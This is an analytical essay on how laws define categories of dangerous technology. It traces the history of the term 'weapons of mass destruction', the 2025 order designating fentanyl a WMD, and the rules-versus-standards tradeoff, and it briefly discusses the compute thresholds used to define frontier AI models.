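# How Dangerous Technologies Are Classified in Law, and What This Means for Defining Frontier and High-Risk AI

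## What does a legal category for a dangerous technology decide?

Governments regulate dangerous technologies largely through legal categories, which are defined classes of things, activities or companies to which special rules apply. United States law has long had categories for weapons of mass destruction (WMD), certain germs and toxins, and powerful computers. More recently, the European Union and some American states have added categories for artificial intelligence (AI), including one for "frontier" models, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose systems. A category boundary is the legal test for whether something is covered. The same object can fall inside one law's boundary and outside another's, even when both laws use the same name for what they regulate.

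A recent example is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that American doctors have prescribed as a painkiller since 1968 and that criminal networks also make and sell. In an executive order of December 15, 2025, President Donald Trump classed "illicit fentanyl", along with the main chemicals used to make it, as a weapon of mass destruction. The Federal Register's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) defines fentanyl as illicit when someone violates federal drug law by making it, distributing it, or holding it in order to do either. The same molecule can therefore be a legal medicine in a hospital and a weapon of mass destruction in a smuggler's possession.

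Federal statutes contain at least four definitions of a WMD, according to *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025). The federal crime of using a WMD covers, among other things, any weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury" through toxic chemicals. It sets no minimum number of victims, so prosecutors have been able to use it against people with pipe bombs. Fentanyl still fits it badly, because dealers want their customers to survive and the customers take the drug willingly. A definition from a 1996 Act, now in a different title of the U.S. Code, covers a weapon or device that "is intended, or has the capability," to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people". Capability alone is enough under that wording, so nobody has to intend harm. One dose of fentanyl couldn't harm enough people to qualify, but a kilogram holds roughly 500,000 lethal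 doses, so a large shipment arguably does, unless a court holds that a package of powder is neither a weapon nor a device.

A kilogram of smuggled fentanyl is thus a WMD under the president's order, possibly one under the 1996 Act and probably not one under the criminal statute. Florida's state-law definition, in the 2017 text from the Florida House of Representatives, also covers devices meant to injure animals or to cause people "severe emotional or mental harm".

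### What depends on the boundary

A legal category first decides which penalties apply. Using a WMD carries any term of years up to life in prison and, if someone dies, possibly the death penalty, according to the U.S. Code (2012). The order could not bring fentanyl dealers within that crime, because a president cannot amend a statute. A prosecutor who charged a dealer with it would still have to prove that the drug was a weapon under the statute's wording.

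The category also affects what the government can do with property. Under the emergency economic powers that presidents already use against traffickers, the Treasury can freeze assets, but the owner keeps title to them. A WMD offence counts as a federal crime of terrorism, and Del Terzo and Dunne point out that the government can permanently confiscate property connected to such a crime. It can do this in a civil case, where it only has to show that its claim is more likely true than false.

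The label also affects which agencies may act. Federal law generally bars soldiers from police work, but section 282 of title 10 makes an exception for emergencies involving a WMD, and Trump told two departments to consider whether fentanyl warranted its use. Section 282 does not define the term, and Del Terzo and Dunne infer that it borrows the definition in the criminal statute, which has no minimum scale. In *The Fentanyl Executive Order and Domestic Military Deployments*, Mirasola (2026) instead uses the definition in the Act that created section 282, the one that requires harm to a significant number of people. His reading is better supported, since Congress passed the two provisions together. He concludes that fentanyl does not meet section 282's requirements anyway, because bags and needles are not weapons in any ordinary sense and the military has no special ability that the police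 need to stop a drug sale. But he thinks a mechanism that released the drug into a crowd would qualify.

The order put duties on government departments. The defense secretary, for instance, had to add fentanyl to the military's instructions for responding to chemical incidents. Private firms received no new obligations, but *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, observed that those selling precursor chemicals now had to worry about being accused of helping WMD terrorism. Other categories in this history do bind private actors directly, such as the listed pathogens, which bring a set of legal duties for any laboratory that holds them.

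Finally, a label can raise public alarm whether or not it changes anyone's legal position. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the agency's head presented the drug as a mass-casualty threat. Trump said at the signing that "200,000 to 300,000 people die every year" (Filter, *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put deaths from synthetic opioids at about 73,000 in 2023. One expert told PolitiFact that the designation might serve as a "political hook for military action", though he doubted that a president needed one. Repeated use can also make a label less alarming. Brookings warned that adding one potent drug after another to the WMD category may weaken controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

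### Ways to draw the line

Lawmakers have five main kinds of boundary to choose from, and most actual definitions mix them.

- A list names the covered items one by one, as the schedules of the federal Controlled Substances Act do for drugs.
- A technical feature or numerical threshold covers whatever has a measurable property: in the 1996 Act, uranium is "highly enriched" once the isotope U-235 makes up 20 percent or more of it.
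- An outcome test covers things by what they do or could cause, such as death or serious injury to "a significant number of people".
- A purpose test covers things by what someone means them for, as the phrase "designed or intended to cause death" does.
- A size test covers companies above a certain revenue or headcount, and California's frontier AI law uses one to reserve its heaviest duties for the richest developers.

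These tests differ in what someone must know to apply them, and when. A customs officer with a laboratory report can apply a list or a percentage on the spot. To apply an outcome test, the officer would have to predict what might happen to the cargo later. A purpose test is harder still, because evidence of a person's intentions usually emerges only after an investigation. Revenue is easy to check in a firm's accounts, but it is a measure of the firm rather than its technology, and a small company can make something dangerous.

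### Where boundaries go wrong

A boundary is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. *Bond v. United States* (2014) is a well-known American example of over-inclusion. Congress had made it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, and had defined the term broadly enough to include toxic chemicals in general. Federal prosecutors used the law to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread an irritant on a former friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Supreme Court rejected the charge, reasoning that the government's reading would turn a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". It narrowed the definition to what people ordinarily mean by a chemical weapon, but only after Bond had been prosecuted.

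The fentanyl order may be both too broad and too narrow. It covers a student who shares a contaminated supply with a friend, if the sharing breaks federal drug law. But it leaves out nitazenes, a separate family of synthetic opioids that Brookings describes as more lethal than the fentanyl class.

Much of this trouble comes from proxies, easily measured stand-ins for the danger a law is meant to address. The 20 percent line for uranium is a proxy for how useful the material would be in a weapon. The case for the fentanyl order uses toxicity as a proxy, on the reasoning that two milligrams can kill, so the drug is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". But toxicity measures what a dose does to the person who takes it, whereas the WMD statutes mostly concern attacks. Total deaths are no better as a proxy. Del Terzo and Dunne note that handguns are used in tens of thousands of homicides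 a year and nobody classes them as WMD.

People can read a list and design around it, as drug networks have long done by altering their formulas slightly so that the new substance is not on the schedule. Lawmakers respond with catch-all clauses, which extend a category to items not named or not yet invented. After years of temporary bans on fentanyl's chemical relatives, Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act in July 2025, which bans them permanently as a class. His December order also has a catch-all, defining core precursors as the main ingredients of illegally made fentanyl and of its close chemical relatives, "such as Piperidone or other Piperidone-based substances". Because "such as" leaves the class open, a trafficker gains little by switching ingredients. But honest chemical exporters also have no document they can check to find out which of their products are covered.

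### Rules and standards

The choice between a closed list and an open phrase is an example of the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards, when deciding a particular case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

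Kaplow compared their costs. Rules are usually dearer to write, because somebody has to research the question in advance and for every situation the rule will govern. Standards are dearer to use, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the court that later judges them. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. In a simplified form, suppose that working out a rule costs F, and that applying the law to one act costs r under a rule and s under a standard, with s larger than r. Over n acts the rule costs F + nr and the standard costs ns, so the rule is cheaper when

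n > F / (s − r).

If a rule costs $1 million to work out in advance and saves $500 each time it is applied, it breaks even after 2,000 acts. Working out the answer beforehand is wasteful for conduct that occurs only a handful of times.

People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out what it requires without much time or expense. Under a standard, many will guess what the law requires, and some will be too cautious while others take chances.

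Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when somebody supplies the detail, as in his earlier work. He thought lawyers confused the two questions when, as they often do, they faulted rules for being over- and under-inclusive and praised standards for fitting the case. Lawmakers can write a rule with as many distinctions as a careful judge would draw, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so critics who compare a blunt rule with a subtle standard are mostly comparing levels of detail. A crude number used as a proxy can therefore be refined without giving up the advantage of settling it early.

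Kaplow's argument helps explain why Congress never specified how many people make "a significant number" in the WMD statutes. WMD attacks are rare and differ from one another, so leaving the figure to a later court did little harm. But fentanyl sales are constant and much alike, so the analysis favors settled rules for them. Drug law already had such rules in its schedules and penalties, and the 2025 order added to them a category that Congress had built for exceptional events.

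Dangerous technologies complicate the analysis in two ways. First, a judge who applies a standard after the event comes too late if the event is a catastrophe, and the threat of punishment deters only people who expect to survive the catastrophe and be caught. Second, rules go out of date. If lawmakers have to redo the research every two years instead of every ten, they incur F five times as often, and the conduct must be five times as frequent to justify a rule. A common compromise is to put a broad phrase in the statute and let an agency fill in the detail by regulation, after the statute passes but before most people have acted. But the agency may never write the regulations. Section 282 requires the defense and justice departments to issue joint regulations on military help in WMD emergencies, and Mirasola found no sign that they exist.

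### Two facts about AI models

Legislators who write AI laws face the same choices, and their laws repeatedly use two technical terms. Developers train a general-purpose AI model on very broad data, such as text, images and computer code, so that it can perform many different tasks. Other firms can then build it into their own products. The same model may draft contracts for a law office and write software for a bank, so a law that regulates models will often apply to different companies than a law that regulates uses.

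Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total amount of work.

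The most important figures in AI law are 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union uses, and 10^26, which California uses. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation per second, they would need about 40 million years to reach the first figure and 400 million to reach the second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in just under four months. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

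These laws use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But as training methods improve, developers get more capability out of each operation, so models trained just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year.

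## How did "weapons of mass destruction" get its meaning?

The term "weapons of mass destruction", which Trump applied to fentanyl in 2025, came into American law from diplomacy. Diplomats had used it for almost three years before they agreed on what it covered. The phrase is older than the atomic bomb. At Christmas 1937, after bombers had hit cities in Spain and China, the Archbishop of Canterbury, Cosmo Gordon Lang, spoke with horror of a wider war fought with "the new weapons of mass destruction". He seems to have meant air raids, but the later legal definition excludes ordinary bombs.

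The official history of the term starts on November 15, 1945, when President Harry Truman read reporters at the White House a joint declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers (Truman Library, 1945). In the declaration, reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005), the three leaders warned of "means of destruction hitherto unknown" against which there could be no adequate military defense. They proposed a United Nations (UN) commission to plan how to remove atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" from national arsenals.

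The leaders did not name the other weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Martin, 2012) reports that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, later claimed to have written the phrase and said he meant it to cover biological as well as nuclear weapons. The claim is plausible because the American biological weapons program was still secret that November, and a vague phrase would have let the leaders include biological weapons without mentioning them.

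The UN General Assembly repeated the wording in its first resolution, of January 24, 1946, which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. That December it widened the phrase to cover weapons adaptable "now or in the future" to mass destruction. "Adaptable" is a very loose test, since enough ordinary bombs can destroy a city. By the end of 1946 the UN had twice called for the elimination of this class of weapons, but the only kind it had named was atomic weapons.

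### Two commissions and the line between them

In February 1947 the Security Council set up the Commission for Conventional Armaments and barred it from matters that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. This clearly gave tanks to the new commission and atomic bombs to the old one, but nobody had said which should handle chemical shells. In August 1947, at the first meeting of the new commission's working committee, the United States proposed a definition of WMD, arguing that the commission needed one to work out which arms fell within its competence. The United Nations' *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948) records that argument and shows that the working committee adopted a definition on September 9, 1947, and the full commission on August 12, 1948.

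The commission defined WMD in a statement about its own powers, which declared that it had jurisdiction over all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and WMD. WMD were to include atomic explosive weapons, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to those. The definition is a list with a catch-all clause at the end, and it was written to divide work between two committees, not to decide whom to prosecute.

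The division still mattered, because it separated the types of weapon that were candidates for abolition from those that would face limits on numbers. *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*, a State Department position paper from September 1947, distinguished the "elimination" of atomic and other mass-destruction weapons from the "regulation" and "reduction" of conventional ones.

The officials' main argument for separate treatment was that atomic energy was unique. They wanted an international authority to own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. The American delegate explained to the working committee that the process that releases energy from the atom also produces the explosive for a bomb, so a government with a civilian program would have a start on a military one. But this argument doesn't explain why the list also put chemical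 weapons on the atomic side, and the position paper hardly discusses them.

The Soviet delegation objected to drawing any line. It called the division artificial and predicted an impasse, arguing that a plan to cut armies should also ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This position also served Soviet interests. The Soviet Union had a very large army and no atomic bomb until 1949, so a joint negotiation would have set the American arsenal against the Soviet army. State Department officials suspected this motive and thought Moscow wanted to embarrass Washington with a ban that nobody could verify.

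The Soviet prediction of an impasse proved correct, although Soviet policy helped to bring it about. The day it adopted the definition, the commission also listed international control of atomic energy among the conditions for the trust that conventional disarmament required, but the atomic talks were already deadlocked. The Soviet and Ukrainian delegates complained that such conditions trapped the commission in a vicious circle. According to a United Nations summary of the debate, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitri Manuilsky, told an Assembly committee that the "artificial distinction" had wrecked the resolution of December 1946. Neither commission produced a disarmament agreement, and in January 1952 the UN replaced both with a single Disarmament Commission. The definition stayed in use, although the question of jurisdiction it was written to answer had disappeared.

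### Why the drafters listed types of weapon

The commission had considered setting the boundary by outcome instead of by a list. According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed to cover any invention that could do as much damage as a plague or a natural disaster such as an earthquake. This test matches the ordinary meaning of "mass destruction" much better than a list does. But it would have been a poor way to divide work between committees, because floods and earthquakes vary widely in size and conventional weapons had just done as much damage as a natural disaster.

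The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of March 9, 1945, destroyed more than twice the area of both atomic bombings combined, according to figures in the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a 1946 government study. In Tokyo, 279 aircraft dropped 1,667 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, which destroyed 15.8 square miles and killed about 84,000 people. The atomic bomb at Hiroshima destroyed 4.7 square miles and killed 70,000 to 80,000, and the one at Nagasaki destroyed 1.8 square miles and killed 35,000 to 40,000. Later estimates of the deaths are higher for all three cities and usually put Hiroshima's toll above Tokyo's.

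W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University makes the same comparison in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2006, revised 2012). Under Lindsay's wording, a fleet of bombers carrying incendiaries would count as a weapon of mass destruction, and the Commission for Conventional Armaments would have lost jurisdiction over a large part of the conventional armaments it was supposed to reduce.

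The atomic bomb differed in how much damage one weapon could do. At Tokyo roughly 300 people died for each aircraft, whereas a single aircraft destroyed the center of Hiroshima. A test based on scale could capture that difference only if its drafters specified whether to measure harm per bomb, per aircraft or per raid. Listing types of weapon avoided this problem but produced some odd results. The 1948 definition covers a chemical shell that could kill a handful of soldiers but not the deadliest air raid of the war.

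### The attempt to keep small nuclear weapons out

Even the clearest item on the list was disputed. In autumn 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a joint commitment to keep WMD out of orbit. The US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons". The broader term would normally ban more, since it adds chemical and biological arms, but the Chiefs liked it because it was also vaguer.

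The Chiefs explained their reasons on October 8 at a meeting of the senior officials who handled arms control, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*. General Barksdale Hamlett, speaking for them, said they had wanted to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, probably for defense against missiles. He also worried that a ban on "nuclear weapons" might be misread as covering nuclear engines for spacecraft. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department supported leaving the term open, arguing that the government had no reason to limit itself on other weapons, but conceded that "no one had a clear idea" why it needed to.

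Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, raised two objections. First, he did not think anyone could define WMD in a way that distinguished an attack on a city with 20 small interceptor missiles from an attack with one large missile. A scale test would have met the same difficulty in 1948. His second objection concerned cheating. William Foster, who directed the government's arms control agency, had noted that the arrangement would not provide for inspection. Wiesner said the only check was the small number of objects in orbit, because the sudden appearance of 100 to 500 would be a warning. That warning would be lost if governments could lawfully fill orbit with nuclear-armed defensive satellites.

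Secretary of State Dean Rusk made a simpler objection, which settled the matter. He said people would generally understand the term to include all nuclear weapons, and if the Americans would say "anything but 'yes'" when asked whether it did, they had better not enter the arrangement at all. Hamlett agreed. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* lists as a conclusion that WMD would have to include every nuclear weapon, and that the United States could accept an explicit mention of them if Moscow preferred it.

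The officials instead kept some flexibility by choosing a nonbinding General Assembly resolution and planning an American statement that would leave a basis for withdrawing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that the Assembly adopted the resolution by acclamation on October 17. The resolution refers to "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses the same phrase. Under this wording, no government could plausibly argue that a nuclear weapon was too small to be covered.

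The Soviet Union took longer to accept the 1948 definition. In the mid-1970s it proposed a treaty against new types of WMD, so negotiators had to decide which weapons were new and which were already covered. Western governments insisted on the 1948 text. Moscow accepted it in 1977, and the General Assembly reaffirmed it that December. By then the original objection no longer applied, because the two commissions had been gone for 25 years and the Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear arsenal.

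### Six meanings in use

International acceptance did not stop other definitions from spreading, particularly in the United States. Carus sorts the ones he collected into six families:

1. nuclear, biological and chemical weapons
2. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which is roughly the 1948 list
3. CBRN weapons plus high explosives
4. CBRN weapons, but only those capable of causing mass destruction or mass casualties
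5. weapons of any type capable of causing mass destruction or mass casualties
6. weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which may extend to massive disruption by other means, such as a cyberattack

The families can look like small variations on one idea, but they give different answers about the same event. Take four hypothetical attacks.

| Family | Chemical attack able to kill ten | Radioactive device able to kill a few | Truck bomb able to kill hundreds | Cyberattack that blacks out a city |
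|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear, biological, chemical | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3. CBRN and explosives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Mass-casualty CBRN | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Any mass-casualty weapon | No | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Mass destruction or effect | If disruptive enough | If disruptive enough | Yes | Yes |

The first three families are lists, and the last three are wholly or partly outcome tests. A truck bomb shows the difference most clearly. It counts as a weapon of mass destruction if the list includes explosives or if the definition depends on casualties instead of a list, but not if the list is limited to CBRN weapons, however many people it could kill. American criminal law, under which people have been prosecuted for pipe bombs, comes closest to the third family.

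### Whether to drop the term

Because the label has so many meanings, several critics have proposed abandoning it or have given reasons to do so. The official British review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, led by Lord Butler in 2004, expressed some sympathy with the view that people now used the phrase in so many ways that it confused readers. For example, the claim that Iraq "had WMD" would be true under the 1948 definition if it held some old chemical shells, but many listeners would think of an atomic bomb.

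Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised American presidents on arms control, objected to the category on technical grounds in *Dismantling the Concept of "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (1998). Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical ones, and no defense against them compares to the masks and protective suits that greatly reduce the harm from a chemical attack. He also warned that grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together can make a nuclear threat look like a proportionate answer to a chemical one and give governments a new reason to keep nuclear weapons. Christian Enemark argued in *Farewell to WMD* (2011) that analysts and officials should stop using the term and discuss each kind of weapon separately.

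The label may also have misled military planners in the opposite direction. Reichart (2001), in *Adversary Use of NBC Weapons*, written for the National Defense University, argued that calling chemical and biological arms WMD had reinforced a belief that enemies would use them only as a last resort, when a regime's survival was at stake. An army that believes this will be less ready for a limited chemical attack early in a war. Reichart's claim is about attitudes, which are hard to measure, but it doesn't assume that anyone used the label in bad faith.

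Michelle Bentley's *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy* (2014) argues that politicians deliberately reshape the concept to suit their aims, and that its vagueness often helps them. The 1963 dispute only partly fits this account. The Joint Chiefs chose the looser term for the room it gave them, but they lost because other officials thought the term already had a meaning that the rest of the world would hold them to.

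Carus gives the critics a similar answer. The phrase appears in treaties still in force, including the Outer Space Treaty and the 1971 treaty against placing such weapons on the seabed, and neither of these defines it. If the term has no settled meaning, a state could put a weapon in orbit and say that the ban never covered it. Dropping the term from speeches would not remove it from the treaties, so Carus wants officials to keep to the 1948 meaning.

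The reply is strong for treaties, but less law now depends on it. Both treaties name nuclear weapons separately, so they cover those whatever WMD means. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban possession of the weapons they cover, wherever a member state puts them. For most states, the phrase "other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" now adds a prohibition mainly for radiological weapons and for weapons that don't yet exist.

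Carus's argument is also not a reason to use the label in a new law or a speech about a particular country, where naming the weapon takes a few extra words. The two positions are compatible to that extent, because officials can keep the 1948 meaning wherever a treaty relies on it and say "chemical" or "nuclear" everywhere else.

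## What happened when "weapon of mass destruction" entered US criminal law?

When Congress made using a weapon of mass destruction a federal crime in 1994, it included ordinary bombs, which the 1948 United Nations definition had left out. The offense, which a crime bill added to the U.S. Code as section 2332a of title 18, originally covered four kinds of weapon. Three were close to those in the UN definition: poison gas, weapons involving a disease organism, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. The fourth was any "destructive device", a term from federal gun law that includes bombs.

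That term covers explosive and incendiary bombs, grenades and mines of any size. It also covers rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive, and most guns with a bore over half an inch wide. Congress set those figures in 1968 to control the sale of such weapons to civilians. In 1994 it reused them to define weapons of mass destruction, without recorded debate.

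The borrowed rule took almost no effort to write, and prosecutors already knew how to prove that something was a destructive device. But Congress had written the rule to identify weapons that needed tighter control than a hunting rifle. A hand grenade plainly does, but that doesn't mean it belongs in the same category as an atomic bomb.

In 1996 Congress amended the section to limit the crime to people acting "without lawful authority", which was sensible because the definition covered much of the army's own arsenal. It also replaced "poison gas" with the longer phrase about toxic chemicals that the fentanyl dispute now depends on.

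### Bombings as WMD cases

The first major WMD prosecution followed the truck bombing that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995. In 1997 a jury convicted Timothy McVeigh of using a WMD and of conspiring to use one, along with murder and explosives charges, and the government executed him in 2001. A separate jury acquitted his accomplice, Terry Nichols, of using the bomb but convicted him of the conspiracy and of involuntary manslaughter. The judge sentenced Nichols to life in prison for the conspiracy, while the general federal conspiracy law would have allowed at most five years.

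Section 2332a also punishes failed attacks severely. Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001. He pleaded guilty to attempted use of a WMD, among other charges, and received a life sentence. Nearly 200 people were on the plane, so a definition based on possible casualties would probably have covered Reid's bomb too.

Such a definition would be a much worse fit for the two pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people and injured more than 260 at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Within days, prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a WMD. Ten years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq on the claim that it was hiding such weapons. Under the definition used in the Boston case, Iraq's army did have WMD in 2003, because it had grenades and rockets like any other army.

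The WMD label made little difference to the penalty in Oklahoma City or Boston, since federal explosives law already allowed a death sentence for a fatal bombing. The label matters more when nobody dies. In October 2018 Cesar Sayoc mailed 16 homemade devices to prominent critics of President Trump, and none went off. He pleaded guilty to 16 counts of using a WMD, each punishable by up to life in prison. The judge concluded that Sayoc had not meant the devices to explode, and sentenced him to 20 years. The statute permits "any term of years", so judges can take into account differences in scale that the definition doesn't cover.

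### The Pentagon's version

The wide definition caused more trouble in the military, which uses definitions to assign responsibilities. In 1998 the Defense Department adopted a definition that, like the criminal statute, included high explosives. In January 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, the lead command for combating WMD. Carus noted that this raised a problem with "clear bureaucratic implications", because nobody could easily say what WMD were. He identified more than 40 official or semi-official definitions. Under the 1998 definition, Strategic Command was nominally responsible for combating nearly all weapons.

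The department narrowed its definition in 2009 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that are "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". The definition excludes missiles and aircraft that can be separated from the weapons they carry. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019), written by an Army officer, still quoted that wording ten years later.

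The change made Strategic Command's job manageable, but it widened the gap between the military and criminal definitions. A pipe bomb is a WMD under federal criminal law but not under the Pentagon's definition. The same is true of a chemical weapon that could kill only a few people, which the 1948 definition would have included.

### Four statutory definitions

Del Terzo and Dunne divide the definitions in federal statutes by whether they depend on the type of weapon or the scale of the harm. The last row covers section 282, the exception that lets soldiers help the police in a WMD emergency.

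| Statute | What it governs | What counts as a WMD | Minimum scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | The crime of using a WMD | Destructive devices; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | None |
| 50 U.S.C. 2902 | International efforts to stop weapons smuggling | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their precursor materials | None |
| 50 U.S.C. 2302 (the 1996 Act) | Preparing for and preventing WMD attacks | Weapons or devices that spread toxic chemicals, disease organisms or radiation | "A significant number of people" |
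| 50 U.S.C. 1801(p) | Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Similar weapons, and explosives | A significant number of people, or a "mass casualty incident" for explosives |
| 10 U.S.C. 282 | Military help to the police | No definition | Disputed |

A pipe bomb in a mailbox meets only the criminal statute's definition. A truck bomb that could bring down an office building also meets the surveillance law's definition, but not that of the 1996 Act, which covers poison, disease and radiation. A nerve agent released in a subway meets all four definitions.

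The criminal statute is thus the easiest to satisfy, although it carries the heaviest penalties. Prosecutors must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone used a weapon, or threatened, attempted or conspired to use one. The surveillance and preparedness laws apply before an attack, when there may be no act to judge, and they set a minimum scale so that they don't cover every violent plan.

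### How fentanyl became a candidate

In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering WMD proposed applying its "assets and capabilities" to fentanyl. According to Brookings, other officials in the first Trump administration resisted, and agencies including the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) thought their existing tools were adequate. Some families of overdose victims kept lobbying for fentanyl to be designated a WMD, including under President Biden. By May 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi was telling reporters that traffickers were "flooding our cities with a weapon of mass destruction, fentanyl" (CTV News, *US says it has busted major fentanyl trafficking network*).

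In Executive Order 14367 that December, published in the Federal Register, Trump did not specify which statutory definition he was relying on. He directed the attorney general to pursue fentanyl prosecutions and longer sentences, and the State and Treasury departments to act against traffickers' assets and the banks involved. He told the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence about WMD to find smuggling networks, and the defense secretary and the attorney general to consider military help under section 282.

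Much of this repeats powers the government already had. Drug law provides heavier sentences when a customer dies, and a 2021 Biden order allows sanctions on foreign traffickers. The instruction on intelligence has a weaker legal basis. The Homeland Security Act does not expressly authorize the department's WMD office to work on fentanyl, so its authority to redirect resources is uncertain.

### The case that it fits

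Fentanyl's lethal dose is comparable to that of traditional nerve agents, and chemical defense experts in the US Army have described a more potent relative, carfentanil, as a potential warfare agent. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas related to fentanyl into a Moscow theater where Chechen militants were holding about 800 hostages. The gas ended the siege and killed more than 110 hostages, or about 130 by other counts.

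Section 2332a mentions toxic chemicals "or their precursors", and the order designates fentanyl's precursors as well as fentanyl itself. A defender of the order can also argue that if one pipe bomb qualifies as a weapon of mass destruction, a poison that has killed hundreds of thousands should too. In 2022 a commission set up by Congress assessed that illicit synthetic opioids had the effect of a "slow-motion weapon of mass destruction".

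Michael O'Hanlon, a defense scholar at Brookings, told PolitiFact that he found the designation plausible (Jacobson, 2025). He conceded that fentanyl kills users one at a time, but pointed out that victims often don't know they have taken it. This partly answers the objection that users take the drug willingly, because someone who buys what looks like a prescription painkiller has not agreed to take fentanyl.

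### Why the wording gets in the way

The criminal statute's words "designed or intended" still don't cover dealers who want their customers to survive. O'Hanlon's point doesn't change this, since hiding an ingredient from a buyer is different from intending to kill him. The chemical must also cause harm through its "release, dissemination, or impact". Del Terzo and Dunne think these words suggest a gas spreading through a place and harming whoever is there. The Moscow operation fits that description, but the sale of a pill hardly does.

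The statutes with a minimum scale raise the problem of how to count victims. Synthetic opioids killed nearly a quarter of a million Americans from 2021 to 2023, but in millions of separate transactions. A single sale usually kills one person or no one, while the whole trade kills an enormous number over several years, but not with any single weapon. The argument from capability avoids this problem by treating a large shipment as the weapon.

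But that argument would also cover lawful fentanyl, since a licensed drug wholesaler's stock could kill just as many people as a smuggler's. Trump excluded lawful fentanyl from his order, but the 1996 Act's definition has no such exclusion. Only the requirement of a "weapon or device" keeps the wholesaler's stock out, and it probably keeps out the smuggler's packages as well.

### Soldiers and section 282

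Even if fentanyl were a WMD, section 282 would impose further conditions. According to Mirasola, the government must face a serious threat to national interests and lack readily available civilian expertise to counter the immediate danger from the weapon. Military capabilities must be "necessary and critical", and enforcement of the criminal laws on WMD, chemical weapons or biological weapons must be seriously impaired without them. He expects courts to defer to the president on whether the threat is serious, but a general likelihood that smuggled fentanyl will eventually kill someone is not an immediate danger.

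The related criminal laws are not much help either. Mirasola found no case since *Bond*, the 2014 ruling about an irritant spread on a mailbox, in which prosecutors used the chemical-weapons statute against a drug trafficker.

Commentators disagreed about what troops could do if the section applied. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Jacobson that the law forbids them to make arrests or take part in searches. The Cipher Brief's *What It Means Now that Fentanyl is Designated a "WMD"* pointed out that officials can waive those limits. According to Mirasola, joint regulations by the two departments can authorize arrests and searches when human life needs immediate protection and civilian officers cannot act. Those regulations do not seem to exist, so there is no legal mechanism for using the exception.

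### Defenders and critics

The DEA's position had changed since the first Trump term. Its administrator, Terrance Cole, who attended the Oval Office signing, wrote that fentanyl was "not a routine narcotics case" and promised to use "every lawful tool", but he did not name any new ones. *DEA Signals Broader Crackdown After Trump Calls Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025), a Military.com report from later that week, noted that the agency had not explained how charges or investigations might change.

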